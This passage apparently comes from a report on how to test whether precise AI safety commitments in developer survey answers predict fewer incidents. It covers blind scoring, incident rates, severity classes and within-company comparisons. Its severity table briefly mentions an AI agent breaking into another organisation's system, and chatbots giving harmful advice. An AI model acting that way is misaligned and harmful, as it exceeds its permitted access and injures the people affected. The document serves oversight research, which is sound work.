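A fair test would start with answers that companies gave before the incidents. It is too late to use the institute's summer survey this way, because anyone who scored it now would know about the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers could instead score the answers to the next edition as soon as they arrive, then publish the scores and their planned analysis before looking at any later incident.

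The scorers should not know which company wrote which answer. An assistant could replace the names of companies, models and executives with neutral labels. Some scorers would still recognise OpenAI from the way it describes its tests, so all scorers should also guess which company wrote each answer. The researchers could then check whether the result holds for answers where scorers failed to identify the company.

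At least two people should score each answer independently, with separate marks for specificity, candour and how strict the promise is. Otherwise a limit of 19 test networks out of 20 would earn the same mark as a limit of 3. Warnings and promises also need separate scores. Each answer should name the model it concerns. For example, the summer survey form listed OpenAI's GPT-5, but OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5.

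Researchers should measure each developer's safety record as incidents per unit of use, such as per million conversations or per thousand hours of work by agents. Developers would have to report incidents and use in the same way, at least to a regulator. Researchers should also decide in advance how to classify severity, then compare developers within each class, so that a false citation and a death are not counted in the same total.

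| Class | Example | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A chatbot gives wrong advice and the user notices | Evaluators who read a random sample of conversations |
| Serious | A user needs hospital treatment or loses savings | Doctors, insurers and courts |
| Loss of control | An agent breaks into another organisation's system | The organisation attacked, and evaluators inside the developer |
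| Catastrophe | Dozens of people die in one event | Official investigators, though such events are too rare to compare |

Reading random samples of conversations would remove much of the advantage a developer gets from not looking for problems. Suppose an evaluator reads 100,000 conversations from each of two developers. If one developer's chatbot gives harmful advice once in 2,000 conversations and the other's once in 1,000, the evaluator should find about 50 cases at the first and 100 at the second. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap. The method would fail for events that happen twice in a million conversations, because the sample would probably contain none. Users' privacy is another obstacle, although evaluators who already work inside companies might be able to read conversations under the companies' own rules.

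The people who judge the incidents should not work for the developer or know how its answers scored. Otherwise, a judge who admires a developer's safety framework might classify the developer's failure as minor.

To find out whether precise answers cause safer conduct, researchers should also compare changes within companies, as Christensen and colleagues did for mines. If Aster, the imaginary developer that writes boilerplate, adopted exact limits in 2027, researchers would check whether its rate of harmful events fell by more than the rate at Birch, which already had exact limits. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between the companies, such as size, but not the effect of a new head of safety who arrives at the same time as the limits.

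New York's law will make such comparisons harder in one way, because from January 2027 all large developers must describe their practices in detail, and there will be no large developers exempt from the requirement to compare them with. Developers just below the law's $500 million revenue threshold could be used instead, but there are too few of them.

Researchers could get more data from a small number of companies by matching each answer to incidents on the same subject. Twelve developers with separate answers on five subjects, such as cyberattacks, self-harm and privacy, would provide 60 pairs instead of 12, though the pairs would not be fully independent. Researchers could then check whether a developer has fewer incidents than usual on the subjects where it answers most precisely. A company's size and general reputation could not explain such a pattern, because they are the same for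 all five subjects. Some subjects are more dangerous than others, so researchers would need to compare each developer's incident rate with the average for that subject.

Such a study would need cooperation from companies that have little reason to offer it. Only five of the nine answered the institute's last survey, and the companies that agreed to share usage and incident figures might be the ones that expected to do well. A regulator could avoid that problem by requiring the figures from every large developer and giving researchers access without publishing their names.
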